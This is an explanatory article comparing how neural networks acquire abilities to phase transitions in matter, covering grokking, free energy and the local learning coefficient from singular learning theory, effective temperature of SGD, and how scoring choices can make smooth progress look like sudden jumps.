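# Phase transitions, nucleation, lock-in and soft modes as analogies for how neural networks learn

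## What is being compared: phases of matter and the training of networks

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the function's outputs fit a collection of examples. Many abilities improve steadily during training, but others seem to be absent for a long time and then appear suddenly. Some physicists and AI alignment researchers (people who study how to make AI systems behave as their developers intend) have compared these sudden changes to phase transitions in matter, as when water freezes or a piece of iron becomes a magnet. The comparison has three main versions. In the first, nucleation, an ability starts as a crystal does, from a small nucleus that forms by chance. In the second, lock-in, early structure fixes the form of whatever develops later. The third, soft modes, treats the directions in which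 a network least resists change as a sign of where it will change.

These analogies all borrow words that have exact meanings in physics. Claims about a training run that use these words are testable only if the words keep those meanings.

### How a network trains

Training reduces the loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct ones. For one example with correct answer y and output ŷ, a common choice is ½(y − ŷ)², so an output of 3 where the answer is 5 gives a loss of 2. *Statistical Mechanics of Deep Learning* (Bahri, Kadmon and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes the training error, which is the average loss over the examples used for training, from the test error, which is the average loss over new examples from the same source. Training can act only on the training error, but developers want a low test error. A network that achieves a low test error is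 said to generalise.

Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. The gradient is the list of slopes of the loss, one per weight. Each step moves every weight against its own slope, by the size of that slope times the learning rate. For example, a toy network might have a single weight w and loss ½(w − 3)². At w = 1 the slope is −2, so with a learning rate of 0.1 the first step takes w to 1.2 and the next to 1.38, and later steps bring it closer to 3. A real network has thousands to billions of weights, and its loss forms a landscape over all of them, with valleys, ridges and passes.

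Computing the exact slope requires going through the whole training set, so in practice each step estimates it from a small random sample, called a mini-batch. The estimate is correct on average but varies from sample to sample, which makes the weights jitter as they descend. This method is called stochastic gradient descent, or SGD. In their review *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, Huang and Deng (2026) treat the jitter as an effective temperature proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size. A learning rate of 0.1 with batches of 100 examples gives a ratio of 0.001, and cutting the batches to 50 doubles it. They caution that SGD noise is stronger in some directions than in others and changes as the weights move, whereas the thermal motion in a glass of water is equally strong in every direction and throughout the glass.

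The starting weights and the order of the examples are also random. A single number, the seed, determines both. Training again with a new seed is the closest equivalent in this field to repeating an experiment with fresh materials.

A capability here is something a test can score, such as addition, where the score is the share of problems a network gets right. A circuit is the group of weights and internal signals that computes the answers. A capability forms when its score leaves chance level, while a circuit forms when researchers can find a working part in the network that was not there earlier in training. The two can happen at different times, because a partly formed circuit may not change any answers.

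### Grokking

Most arguments about sudden learning eventually come back to grokking, in which a network abruptly begins to generalise long after it has fitted its training data. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) reported and named this effect in *Grokking*. They trained a small transformer (the architecture behind today's language models) to fill in tables of mathematical operations. It had two layers and about 400,000 weights, not counting those that encode the symbols. In their best-known run, the operation was division modulo 97, which has 97 × 96 = 9,312 possible questions. They gave the network the answers to half of them. Each number appeared as an arbitrary symbol, so the symbols did not show which numbers were neighbours. Accuracy on the training half was close to perfect in under 1,000 steps. On the other half, the network barely generalised until step 100,000, and its accuracy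 took close to a million steps to reach the same level.

The stretch from step 100,000 to step 1,000,000 is nine-tenths of the run. The rise looks steep because Power and colleagues plotted it on a logarithmic axis, where that stretch is only as wide as the one from 10,000 to 100,000. The generalisation was certainly late, but whether it was abrupt depends on whether training time is measured on a linear or a logarithmic scale.

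Power and colleagues found that grokking typically happened when the training set was barely large enough for the network to generalise in the steps allowed. With more data, the two accuracy curves stayed closer together. When they trained networks on 25–30% of the table for the product of permutations of five objects, removing one more percentage point of the data lengthened the median time to generalise by 40–50%. At that rate, going from 30% to 25% would multiply the time by between 5 and 8. The time needed to fit the training data stayed between 1,000 and 10,000 steps. Weight decay, which keeps shrinking all the weights towards zero, more than halved the data needed to generalise, compared with most of the other variants they tried.

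Some of these networks had visible order in their learned weights. For modular addition, plots of the weights for the different numbers tended towards circles or cylinders, which match the way modular arithmetic wraps around.

*Omnigrok* (2022) later reported grokking on handwritten digits, film reviews and molecules, though the set-up was slightly non-standard and the effect was usually milder. *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (Miller, O'Neill and Bui, 2023) found it in linear regression and in Gaussian processes, a statistical method with no layers or neurons. A long delay before generalisation is therefore poor evidence on its own for anything crystal-like inside a network.

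### Phases and free energy

A phase is a state of matter with its own large-scale properties. Qureshi's *Statistical Mechanics* (2021) distinguishes ice, water and vapour by their density, and magnetised from unmagnetised iron by whether it acts as a magnet. Water molecules are the same in every phase and interact by the same rule, but the phases differ in how the molecules are arranged together. For this reason, Swarthmore College's *Week 12 Conceptual Overview* (2021) describes phase changes as a cooperative phenomenon.

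Matter at a given temperature tends towards the phase with the lowest free energy, which is energy minus temperature times entropy. Entropy measures, on a logarithmic scale, how many microscopic arrangements look the same from outside. Ice has low energy because its molecules bond well, and liquid water has high entropy because its molecules can be arranged in many more ways. Melting a mole of ice (18 grams) takes about 6,010 joules and adds about 22 joules per kelvin of entropy. If we treat both figures as constant, then at 10 °C below freezing, or 263 kelvin, temperature times the added entropy is 263 × 22 ≈ 5,790 joules. This is about 220 joules less than the energy needed to melt the ice, so ice has the lower free energy. At 10 °C above freezing, the product is about 6,230 joules, so liquid water has the lower free energy by a similar amount. The two phases have equal free energy at 273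 kelvin, the melting point.

Physicists describe a transition by plotting an order parameter against a control parameter. The control parameter is what the experimenter varies, such as temperature. The order parameter is near zero in the disordered state and clearly non-zero once structure has formed. In a magnet, the order parameter is the magnetisation, the net alignment of the atoms' tiny magnets. For the networks that learned modular addition, the order parameter could be a score for how closely the learned weights fall on a circle, and the control parameter could be the fraction of the table in the training set.

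### Jumps, gradual transitions and crossovers

A simple formula for the free energy near a transition is f = r m² + ½m⁴, where m is the order parameter and r is the control parameter, which falls as the material cools. When r is positive, f is lowest at m = 0. When r is negative, f is lowest at m = ±√(−r), so the size of m is 0.1 when r = −0.01 and 0.5 when r = −0.25. This is called a continuous transition, because the old state loses stability gradually and the order grows from zero without a jump. Iron goes through one when there is no external magnetic field, although its measured curve is not exactly a square root.

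The formula is symmetric between m and −m, but the cooled magnet ends up with one sign or the other. Physicists call this symmetry breaking. The rules allow several equivalent outcomes, and a small chance event determines which one occurs. Networks have a symmetry of this kind, since exchanging two hidden units and their connections doesn't change the function the network computes. Huang and Deng liken the specialisation of neurons during training to symmetry breaking, but they add that the exchange symmetry survives and that whether there is a sharp transition depends on the model.

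Changing the formula to f = r m² − 2m⁴ + m⁶ gives a different sequence. Above r = 4/3, the only minimum is at m = 0. Between 4/3 and 1, there is also an ordered minimum, but the disordered one is lower. At r = 1 the two are equally low, and the ordered state is already at m = 1 (or −1), separated from m = 0 by a hump of height 4/27, about 0.15. Between 1 and 0, the ordered state is lower, but m = 0 remains a local minimum. Below 0, only the ordered state is left. Grover's *Lecture 19* shows the same sequence as temperature falls. This is a first-order transition, in which the system switches between two separate stable states, the order parameter jumps, and the system can get stuck.

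The system can get stuck between r = 1 and r = 0, where the disordered state is metastable, meaning stable against small disturbances although a better state exists. Clean water can stay liquid well below 0 °C for this reason. The lecture notes *Phase transitions* describe the opposite case, a superheated liquid, as long-lived but delicate, since any disturbance makes it evaporate. Metastability produces hysteresis, in which the state depends on the direction from which r is approached. Without noise, this happens between r = 0 and r = 4/3. As r is slowly lowered, m stays at 0 until r = 0, then jumps to about 1.15. When r is raised again, the ordered state lasts until r = 4/3.

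David Tong's lecture notes explain that a magnet can show both types of transition. The transition is continuous when there is no outside field. It is first-order when the field is the control parameter, and reversing the field while the iron is cold flips the magnetisation from one sign to the other. If the iron is instead cooled from high temperature in a weak, steady field, the magnetisation rises quickly near the zero-field transition temperature but stays smooth everywhere. This is a crossover, a rapid change that never becomes a true transition, however large the system. Even a true transition is perfectly sharp only in an infinitely large system and is smoothed out in a finite one, so a single steep curve from one network could be a first-order jump, a continuous transition or a crossover.

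### The three analogies

Supercooled water freezes by nucleation. Molecules form clusters with the arrangement of ice by chance, and small clusters dissolve again because forming their surface raises the free energy more than forming their interior lowers it. A cluster above a critical size, called a nucleus, grows without further luck. In the analogy, a network in training sits in a metastable state, for example one in which it has memorised its training answers. Mini-batch noise then happens to assemble enough of a general solution for gradient descent to improve on it, and the capability appears soon afterwards.

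**Early lock-in.** A growing crystal adds atoms at positions set by its existing lattice, so the first layers determine the orientation of the rest. Diamond persists at room pressure even though graphite has the lower free energy. For networks, the claim is that early features determine which later features are useful, and that an accident or a batch of data near the start has an effect that later training can no longer remove. This is a stronger claim than path dependence, which requires only that the finished network be sensitive to the details of its training.

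In some crystals, the atoms have a **soft mode**, a shared pattern of vibration whose restoring force weakens as the temperature nears a transition. When the force reaches zero, the crystal distorts along that same pattern, so the soft mode can be used to predict the new structure. The counterpart in a network would be a combination of weights along which the loss curves only slightly, and less and less as training goes on. Researchers would then know beforehand what was about to form. The difficulty is that, as Huang and Deng describe, large networks have many nearly flat directions anyway, a good part of them by-products of symmetry.

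### Where the comparison comes from

Jonas Hallgren sets out the crystal analogy in *Have You Tried Thinking About It As Crystals?*, a LessWrong post that is part essay and part dialogue at a house party. He starts from shard theory, the idea that a trained network contains many context-dependent drives rather than a single goal. He proposes that shards form like crystal domains, each around its own early nucleus, with inconsistent behaviour concentrated at the boundaries. He compares fine-tuning, the further training of a network on a new objective such as human ratings, to reheating that remelts the surface but leaves the deep structure frozen. Hallgren puts his average certainty at 60–75% and says he developed the text by running simulated scenarios with the language model Claude. One of his characters concedes that nobody yet knows whether the specific predictions hold.

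A technical companion to the post added nucleation rates and soft modes, again as hypotheses for experiments to test. One reader complained that it quoted equations, made no progress with them and returned to the metaphor more confused than before. Hallgren replied that the criticisms were fair and that he should not have released the piece in that state. Another reader doubted that there is usually any barrier to cross, and thought that the network typically goes downhill the whole time, though slowly in places. This is the most serious of the objections, because without a barrier there is no metastable state and nucleation cannot occur.

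A separate LessWrong post, by a doctoral student in a quantum chemistry laboratory, compares training with a precipitation reaction, in which dissolved ions lock together into a solid. In this analogy, many weak proto-circuits appear during nucleation, the useful ones strengthen rapidly during growth, and the leftovers are cleared away during rearrangement. The author admits to a fair amount of handwaving.

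Physicists had studied learning as a problem in statistical mechanics for decades before this, with more precise results. Sompolinsky, Tishby and Seung (1990), in *Learning from examples in large neural networks*, analysed single-layer networks that learn at a definite temperature, and calculated how the error on new examples falls as the training set grows. If the weights vary continuously and the training error is smooth, the error on new examples eventually shrinks in proportion to one over the number of examples. The network can jump to perfect generalisation when its weights are restricted to discrete values. For training sets of intermediate size, the perfect state coexists with a metastable spin glass, a disordered state associated with many minima separated by high barriers. Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby (1992), in *Statistical mechanics of learning from examples*, extended the analysis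 and proposed a classification of learning curves, some gradual and some discontinuous.

So first-order transitions occur in learning machines, at least in solvable ones, but this lends only limited support to the crystal posts. Modern networks have continuous weights, for which this theory predicts gradual improvement once examples are plentiful. The control parameter also differs. The older theory is used to find the favoured state for each number of examples, while the crystal posts describe how one network changes over training time.

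Daniel Murfet makes the same distinction in a discussion of singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which many settings of the weights give the same function. In a Bayesian phase transition, the favoured region of weights switches as the number of samples grows. In a dynamical one, the path of SGD is influenced for some time by one critical point of the loss (a point where all the slopes are zero) and then by another. Murfet did not believe that the deep learning literature had an agreed formal definition of dynamical transitions. According to *Math for AI safety* (2026), it is still a central open question whether the geometry in singular learning theory predicts the solutions that gradient descent selects. Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2026) begin to address this in *Almost Bayesian* by deriving a link between SGD and Bayesian sampling, but their result concerns the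 late stage of training, so it is of limited help in understanding when a capability first appears.

### What each analogy predicts

In their pure forms, the analogies lead to different expectations about training runs that differ only in random seed. In the table, "reversing conditions" means returning a control parameter, such as the amount of data or the strength of weight decay, to its earlier value and continuing to train.

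| | Nucleation | Early lock-in | Soft modes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **How the capability appears** | A plateau, then a jump | Either way; the prediction is about which version appears | A gradual rise from zero |
| **Spread of arrival times** | Wide, because each run waits for a rare event | No definite prediction; finished networks differ by seed or by early data | Narrow, because every run loses stability at about the same point |
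| **Effect of noise** | More noise shortens the wait, until it starts to destroy nuclei | Strong early in training, weak later | Blurs the onset but is not needed to cause it |
| **Advance warning** | Little, apart from clusters that form and vanish | Early structure foretells the final form | Slower recovery and larger fluctuations along one direction |
| **Reversing conditions** | The capability persists (hysteresis) | The early structure persists, short of retraining drastic enough to destroy it | The capability fades again at the point where it appeared |

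Lock-in can occur with either of the others, since a network might commit early to one version of a solution and still acquire the capability late, suddenly or gradually. Soft modes and jumps can also occur together. In the formula with the m⁶ term, the restoring force at m = 0 vanishes as r falls to 0, as it does in the continuous case, but the order parameter then jumps to 1.15. A softening direction indicates that the present state is about to become unstable, but how far the network then moves depends on the shape of the landscape farther from that state.

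## Choosing what stands for energy, entropy, temperature and size

Physicists agree on what the energy, entropy and temperature of water are, but there are no agreed equivalents for a training run. A run has a loss, a learning rate, a batch size, a number of weights and a number of examples, and anyone who claims that a network went through a phase transition has to choose which of these stands for energy, entropy, temperature or size. Different choices can lead to different conclusions about the same run.

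### Energy

Most comparisons take the loss as the energy, but there are several losses to choose from. Gradient descent acts on the training loss, and researchers can compute it exactly. In grokking, however, a network that has memorised half of a division table and a network that can actually divide may both have a training loss near zero, so the training loss doesn't distinguish the two states whose competition needs explaining.

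The population loss is the average over every example the source could produce. It immediately distinguishes a network that memorises from one that divides. Outside toy problems, though, researchers can only estimate it from test examples, and training never uses it. A memorised solution is usually not a minimum of the population loss, so a map of that landscape can miss the valley the network is in.

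The regularised loss adds a penalty for large weights, which is roughly the effect of weight decay. Suppose two solutions both have zero training loss, with squared weights that sum to 400 and 100. A penalty of 0.0001 times that sum gives them energies of 0.04 and 0.01, so the solution with smaller weights now has the lower energy. But the energies, and any barrier between the solutions, then depend on the strength of the penalty.

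Even without mini-batch noise, gradient descent doesn't follow the slopes of the loss exactly, because its steps have a finite length. According to Huang and Deng, the weights follow, to a first approximation, the slopes of L + (η/4)|∇L|², where L is the loss, η is the learning rate and |∇L|² is the sum of the squared slopes. For the loss ½(w − 3)² at w = 1, the slope is −2, so a learning rate of 0.1 adds 0.1 to a loss of 2. The extra term is zero wherever the slopes are zero, so it changes the route between minima more than their depth. *Thermodynamic Irreversibility of Training Algorithms* (2026) derives an expression of the same form from the entropy that noisy training produces.

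### Entropy and the local learning coefficient

The natural counterpart of entropy is the volume of weights that have nearly the same loss as a given solution. This volume can be infinite, since a weight that the network doesn't use can take any value. It also depends on how the weights are scaled. A ReLU unit outputs its input when that input is positive and zero otherwise, so multiplying the unit's incoming weights by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the network's function the same but changes the curvature of the loss.

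Singular learning theory avoids much of this by measuring how fast the volume shrinks instead of how large it is. Let V(ε) be the volume of the region of weights around a solution where the loss is within ε of the solution's loss. For small ε, V(ε) is approximately c × ε^λ, apart from a possible logarithmic factor. The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. A lower λ means a more degenerate solution, where the weights can vary in more ways with little increase in loss.

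*Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives exact values for simple cases. If the loss is w₁² + w₂², then λ = 1, so making ε a hundred times smaller makes the volume a hundred times smaller. If the loss is w₁⁴ + w₂⁴, then λ = ½, and the same change makes the volume only ten times smaller. In sums like these, each quadratic direction adds ½ to λ, each quartic direction adds ¼, and each unused weight adds nothing. Replacing w₁² with 50w₁² leaves λ unchanged because the steepness affects only the constant c, so thinking of λ as the breadth of a valley is misleading.

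For a real network, researchers estimate λ by sampling. They let the trained weights drift under added noise, with a weak pull back toward their starting values, and record how far the loss rises on average. Dividing this rise by the sampling temperature gives the estimate. In a purely quadratic valley with d directions, the average rise is d/2 times the temperature, so the estimate is d/2, the correct value. λ is strictly defined only at a minimum, but researchers use the estimator throughout training.

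### Temperature

The usual formula for effective temperature, learning rate divided by batch size, comes from treating SGD as a noisy differential equation. If the batch size is B and the slope has variance C across training examples, the slope estimated from a batch has variance C/B. Each step moves the weight by the learning rate η times this estimate, which adds η²C/B to the weight's variance. Training time is naturally measured as the number of steps times η, because two short steps carry the weight about as far downhill as one step twice as long. One unit of this time contains 1/η steps, so it adds ηC/B to the variance.

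A particle in a fluid, pulled downhill while molecules jostle it, obeys the same kind of equation. In suitable units, the jostling adds 2T to the variance of its position per unit of time, where T is the temperature. Setting 2T equal to the corresponding variance for the weights, ηC/B, gives T = ηC/(2B). With C = 1, η = 0.1 and B = 100, T is 0.0005. At equilibrium, the probability of a state with energy E is proportional to exp(−E/T), so if two equally wide valleys differed in loss by 0.001, the weights would be in the lower one about 7.4 times as often as in the higher one. With batches of 50, the ratio would fall to about 2.7.

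Developers can test the derivation by multiplying the learning rate and the batch size by the same factor. This keeps the noise per unit of training time the same, so the run should follow much the same course. *On the Generalization Benefit of Noise in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2020) derives this linear scaling rule, assuming a learning rate well below a critical value. In practice, this usually requires small batches.

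### Where the effective temperature fails

The formula exp(−E/T) requires uniform noise, but SGD noise tends to be strongest where the loss curves most and to fade where the gradients of individual training examples do. *Can Stationary Distributions of Scale-Invariant Neural Networks Be Described by the Thermodynamics* (2025) cites a proof by Chaudhari and Soatto that the long-run distribution of the weights follows the training loss if and only if the noise is the same in all directions. Otherwise, some other function acts as the energy, and the relevant barriers are in that function rather than in the loss. The same paper describes an attempt to define a separate temperature for each layer, but these temperatures depended on the training settings in a more complicated way than η/B.

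Training may also never reach equilibrium. In water at equilibrium, every microscopic process happens as often as its reverse. Huang and Deng describe how SGD can settle into a steady state in which the weights keep circulating after the loss has stopped changing. Such a system may not favour the state with the lowest free energy.

Optimisers other than plain SGD need different temperature formulas. Momentum, which carries over part of each step into the next, multiplies the temperature by 1/(1 − μ), where μ is the fraction carried over, so the common setting of 0.9 makes it ten times higher. Adam, the usual optimiser for transformers, divides each slope by a running estimate of its typical size. When noise dominates, that size is proportional to 1/√B, so the average movement over k steps is proportional to kη√B and the variance to kη². Malladi, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *On the SDEs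 and Scaling Rules for Adaptive Gradient Algorithms*, conclude that when the batch size quadruples, the learning rate should only double, whereas with SGD it should quadruple. Their experiments on vision and language models supported the rule. η/B is therefore the wrong temperature for a study that trains with Adam. They also showed that when the noise is small compared with the average slope, no stochastic differential equation describes these optimisers.

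The strictest test so far is in *The Kinetics of Training* (2026) by Dong, an independent researcher working with small transformers. Dong counted a source of noise as a temperature only if it was equal in all directions, did not depend on the state of the network, and led to the distribution exp(−E/T). Learning rate, batch size, mini-batch noise, dropout (randomly switching off units during training), weight decay and rescaled combinations of these all failed. Raising the learning rate sped up training but gave no net help in crossing barriers. Only adding equal random noise to all the weights produced a true temperature. Failing this test doesn't make SGD noise irrelevant. *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports that escape times in one small linear network did follow the thermal formula. The safer conclusion is that η/B can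 guide changes in the amount of noise, but that using equilibrium formulas requires separate evidence for each set-up.

### The free energy of a solution

Singular learning theory studies Bayesian learning, which has no SGD noise. A Bayesian learner starts with a prior, a probability for every setting of the weights, and multiplies it by exp(−nL), where n is the number of examples and L is the average loss on them. Rescaling the result so that it totals one gives the posterior. If the energy is L, comparing exp(−nL) with exp(−E/T) gives a temperature of 1/n, so the temperature falls as the number of examples grows. It does not depend on the learning rate or the batch size.

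The free energy of a region of weights is minus the logarithm of its total posterior weight before rescaling. (All logarithms here are natural.) For a region around a solution, it is approximately

F ≈ nL + λ log n.

The term nL is the penalty for a poor fit, which grows by L with each new example. The term λ log n is the penalty for needing precise weights. Because exp(−nL) falls by a factor of e when the loss rises 1/n above its minimum, the weights that matter are those whose loss is within about 1/n of the minimum. Their volume is V(1/n), or about c × n^(−λ), and minus the logarithm of this is λ log n − log c. The short formula leaves out log c, the effect of the prior and a correction that grows only as log log n.

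Suppose that solution B has a loss 0.01 lower than solution A, but a λ that is 5 higher. Relative to A, B's better fit lowers F by 0.01n, and its extra precision raises F by 5 log n. At n = 1,000 these terms are 10 and 34.5, so A is far more probable. They are equal at about n = 4,170, where both are 41.7. At n = 10,000 they are 100 and 46, and B has nearly all the probability. The changeover is quick, because a difference of one in F changes the odds by a factor of e. At 3,500 examples the odds are about 330 to 1 in favour of A, and at 5,000 they are about 1,700 to 1 in favour of B. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) describes this kind of switch as a first-order Bayesian transition.

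The neglected constants can move the crossing. If they add 3 to B's disadvantage, the crossing shifts to about 4,510. If B has both the lower loss and the lower λ, there is no crossing, and B is favoured at every n for which the formula holds. If the losses are equal, whichever of A and B has the lower λ is favoured, by a margin that grows as log n. This case is relevant to grokking when the energy is the training loss. The formula then explains why a general solution with a lower λ would be favoured over a memorised one, but not why the network takes so long to find it.

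### Size, and the quantity that varies

A physicist can make a transition sharper by studying a larger sample at the same temperature. In the free-energy formula, the number of examples, n, is both the size and the control parameter, so adding examples enlarges the system and cools it at the same time. For a given pair of solutions, the switch happens at one finite n and has a fixed width. Physicists' finite-size tests check whether a transition sharpens as the system grows, and to run one here a researcher would need to increase a second quantity, such as the number of weights. Not every network has such a switch. *Quenched Ensemble Sampling* (2026) searched the posteriors of several networks for the two separate energy peaks that mark a first-order transition and found no evidence of such a transition.

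Four quantities commonly serve as the control parameter, and each calls for a different experiment:

- **Sample size.** The researcher compares posteriors, or fully trained networks, for data sets of different sizes.
- **Training time.** The researcher follows one network, usually with everything else fixed.
- **Model size.** This changes the space of weights itself, so a large network cannot simply pick up where a small one stopped, and there is no direct way to look for hysteresis.
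- **Regularisation strength.** This changes the energy. It can go up and down again within one run, which makes it well suited to looking for hysteresis.

Regularisation is also easy to misplace in the free-energy formula. A fixed penalty added to the average loss is multiplied by n along with the rest of the loss, so it belongs in the main term, while a fixed prior affects only the constants that the formula neglects.

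The most common mistake is to read a result about n, the number of training examples, as a result about training time. The free energy is an integral over all the weights in a region, whether or not training could reach them. At any given step, a network has just one set of weights, which it reached by one path. If training repeatedly uses a fixed data set, n never changes, so the run cannot have gone through a transition in n. n and training time are more closely related when a network sees every example only once, because the number of examples then grows with the number of steps. Even then, 4,170 examples make up only 42 batches of 100, and after 42 steps most networks are still far from either solution.

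Researchers are trying to narrow this gap. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) analyses gradient descent with added noise and finds a pull towards more degenerate regions among solutions of equal loss. This result describes movement over time, but for a simpler kind of noise than SGD's. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) treats the neighbourhood of each saved copy of the network as a separate small Bayesian model. This gives a way to measure the network as it was when each copy was saved, but no law for how it moves from one copy to the next.

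### A direct comparison in the toy model of superposition

In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023), Chen, Lau and colleagues compared the two kinds of transition in a network small enough to analyse exactly. The network compresses six inputs, only one of which is non-zero at a time, into two numbers and is trained to reconstruct all six from them. Packing many features into fewer dimensions in this way is called superposition. The network can represent each input as an arrow in the plane, and in many solutions the tips of the arrows form a regular polygon. The hexagon represents all six inputs, while the pentagon leaves one out.

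The pentagon has a loss of 0.06874 and a λ of 7, and the hexagon has a loss of 0.04819 and a λ of 8.5. The hexagon's λ is higher by 1.5 because three weights that are free in the pentagon (two for the sixth arrow and one for its offset) are fixed in the hexagon, and each adds ½. From these values alone, the short formula puts the crossing near n = 445. Chen and colleagues included a constant of about 2.75 for the effect of the prior, which raised the prediction to 601. They then sampled the posterior directly, using ten data sets for each value of n, and saw the hexagon take over between 600 and 700. The theory therefore worked well here, but only with the constant included.

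The comparison with training used SGD on 1,000 examples in batches of 20, with a learning rate of 0.005, for 4,500 passes through the data (225,000 steps). The runs started close to a high-loss four-armed arrangement to make transitions easier to see, and even then only a minority of 30 seeds showed one. Another 400 runs started from random samples of the posterior at n = 100. The loss stayed on plateaus at the values of known solutions and dropped suddenly between them, and the estimated λ rose with each drop.

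No run went from the pentagon to the hexagon, even though the formula with its constant makes the hexagon about 1,700 times as probable at n = 1,000. Chen and colleagues suggest that the two solutions may be far apart or have a high barrier between them, or that the transition is possible but very unlikely at any one step. Either way, training may never reach a solution that is heavily favoured in the Bayesian sense.

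They proposed a weaker link in the other direction. Under their Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, whenever SGD moves from one solution to another, the posterior makes the same move at some value of n. For example, some runs went from a four-armed arrangement to the pentagon, and the formula places the posterior's move near n = 380. The evidence supported the hypothesis for most of the transitions they saw and was inconclusive for two. Even if the hypothesis holds generally, it would help rule out some transitions but wouldn't predict when the others happen.

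### Stages in small transformers

Hoogland and colleagues applied the same measurement to transformers, whose solutions nobody knows in advance. Their language model had two layers and about 3 million weights. They estimated λ throughout training and placed a boundary wherever its curve levelled off. They then looked separately for changes in the network's behavior on each side of a boundary. In the table, a token is a word or piece of a word, and an attention head is a component that brings in information from earlier tokens.

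| Steps | Change in test loss | Change in estimated λ | What the network acquired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | Predictions from the current token alone |
| 900–6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | Common short phrases; use of word position |
| 6,500–8,500 | −0.18 | −1.57 | Heads that look at the previous token |
| 8,500–17,000 | −0.40 | +8.62 | Heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict what followed it |
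| 17,000–50,000 | −0.34 | +1.77 | Nothing significant found |

The match between boundaries and abilities is useful because estimating λ requires no knowledge of what the network is learning. Runs with other seeds divided into similar stages. However, a stage may not be a phase transition. *Math for AI safety* describes λ as jumping at discrete moments, but the two largest rises here took 900 and 5,600 steps. The method also finds boundaries wherever a smoothed curve pauses, which can happen during a gradual process.

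The falls in λ are harder to reconcile with the theory. Hoogland and colleagues also trained a transformer with about 50,000 weights to infer a linear rule from examples in its input. Its λ rose by 149 while it learned to do this, then fell by 12.3 and by 44.1 over the next two stages, while the loss continued to fall slightly. In the free-energy formula, ignoring the constants, a solution with both a lower loss and a lower λ has the lower free energy at every sample size n, so a critical sample size cannot explain why that solution came later. Hoogland and colleagues say that fully explaining these stages is an open problem, and they did not show that changes in degeneracy cause changes in ability.

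### Spins and phase diagrams

*Phase diagram and eigenvalue dynamics of stochastic gradient descent* (Park, Lucini and Aarts, 2025) rewrites the squared-error loss to resemble the energy of a disordered magnet. The outputs of the last hidden layer represent spins (the atomic magnets), which can take any value between −1 and 1. The final weights determine how strongly the spins interact, and the correct answers act as an external field. Temperature is the learning rate divided by the batch size (η/B), and the variance of the initial weights represents disorder.

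They tested this on a network with hidden layers of 32 and 16 units, training 100 copies at each combination of settings. The networks learned well when temperature and initial variance were both low. High variance left training jammed, and at a temperature of around 1 or more, noise prevented it from converging. They trained only the middle layer of weights and fixed the final layer at its correct values, so the interactions between spins did not vary with the initial variance, although the analogy suggests they would. The phases also describe only the outcome of a whole run. This helps with choosing a learning rate, but a network that ends in the well-trained phase could have acquired its abilities suddenly or gradually.

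*Spectral phase transitions and trainability in neural network learning dynamics* (Park, Bocchi and colleagues, 2026) analyses a linear network in which the transition does happen at a definite time. The initial weight matrix is random, and its eigenvalues (strictly, those of the matrix multiplied by its transpose) fill a continuous band. Training shrinks the band and strengthens the one pattern that the network has to learn. At a critical time, an eigenvalue belonging to that pattern separates from the band. Under the paper's equations and scaling, for a large square matrix with initial standard deviation σ, this happens at the step t where (1 − η)^t falls to 1/(1 + σ). With η = 0.1, that is between steps 6 and 7 for σ = 1, and just after step 13 for σ = 3.

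The separation doesn't depend on a chance fluctuation, and every large network with the same settings reaches it at the same time. The average loss falls by 19% at every step, both before and after the separation. This run has a sharp transition if the order parameter is the separated eigenvalue's alignment with the correct pattern, but not if it is the loss.

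## Checking whether a jump in capability is real and repeats across runs

A poorly chosen measure can hide a transition, as the loss does in the linear network just described. It can also make steady progress look like a transition. Before asking what kind of transition a network went through, a researcher has to check that its ability really jumped and that the jump was not an accident of one run. The procedure has four steps:

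1. Score the same outputs with a measure that gives partial credit, such as the probability of the correct answer, as well as with a pass/fail mark.
2. Plot the scores on a linear axis as well as a logarithmic one.
3. Repeat the training with many seeds, keeping everything else fixed.
4. Look at the whole distribution of scores across the runs, not only the average.

### How scoring and axes can create a jump

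Suppose an answer is ten tokens long, and a network gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others. An exact-match test gives credit only if all ten tokens are right, which happens with probability p^10. This is 0.6% when p = 0.6, 11% when p = 0.8 and 60% when p = 0.95.

Language models usually train on a loss of −log p per token, so p = exp(−loss) and the exact-match score is exp(−10 × loss). In the made-up example below, the loss halves each time the network becomes ten times larger. Real language models follow similar smooth laws.

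| Weights | Loss per token | p | Exact-match score | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 1 | 0.37 | 0.005% | 6.3 |
| 1 billion | 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.7% | 3.9 |
| 10 billion | 0.25 | 0.78 | 8% | 2.2 |
| 100 billion | 0.125 | 0.88 | 29% | 1.2 |
| 1 trillion | 0.0625 | 0.94 | 54% | 0.6 |

The exact-match score is close to zero for the two smallest networks and then rises sharply with size, although the number of wrong tokens falls steadily from the smallest network up. A short test exaggerates the jump. On 100 questions, the network with 1 billion weights would score zero about half the time. The smallest network gets one answer in 22,000 right, so it would appear to lack the ability completely on almost any test.

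The flat start also depends on the scale of the horizontal axis. On a logarithmic axis, the five networks are evenly spaced and the score starts to rise sharply near the middle. On a linear axis, the four smaller networks lie in the first tenth of the plot, where the score reaches 29%, and it then rises more and more slowly. For changes over training time, as in grokking, it helps to report both how many steps a rise took and the ratio of the step number at its end to the step number at its start.

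A threshold has an even stronger effect. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a hidden score that grows smoothly as *a* log *s* + *b*, where *s* is the scale of the model. If a test reports only whether this score is above some value, its result jumps from 0 to 1 when the score passes that value. Multiple-choice marking has the same effect on each question. If the correct option's probability, *p*, rises from 0.30 to 0.34 while its closest rival falls from 0.32 to 0.30, the mark goes from 0 to 1. The squared error on the correct option, (1 − *p*)², falls only from 0.49 to 0.44. The Brier score, a common continuous measure, consists of squared errors like this one.

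Researchers who give partial credit still need to look at individual questions. If a network learns a hundred questions abruptly, but each at a different time, its average score rises smoothly under any measure.

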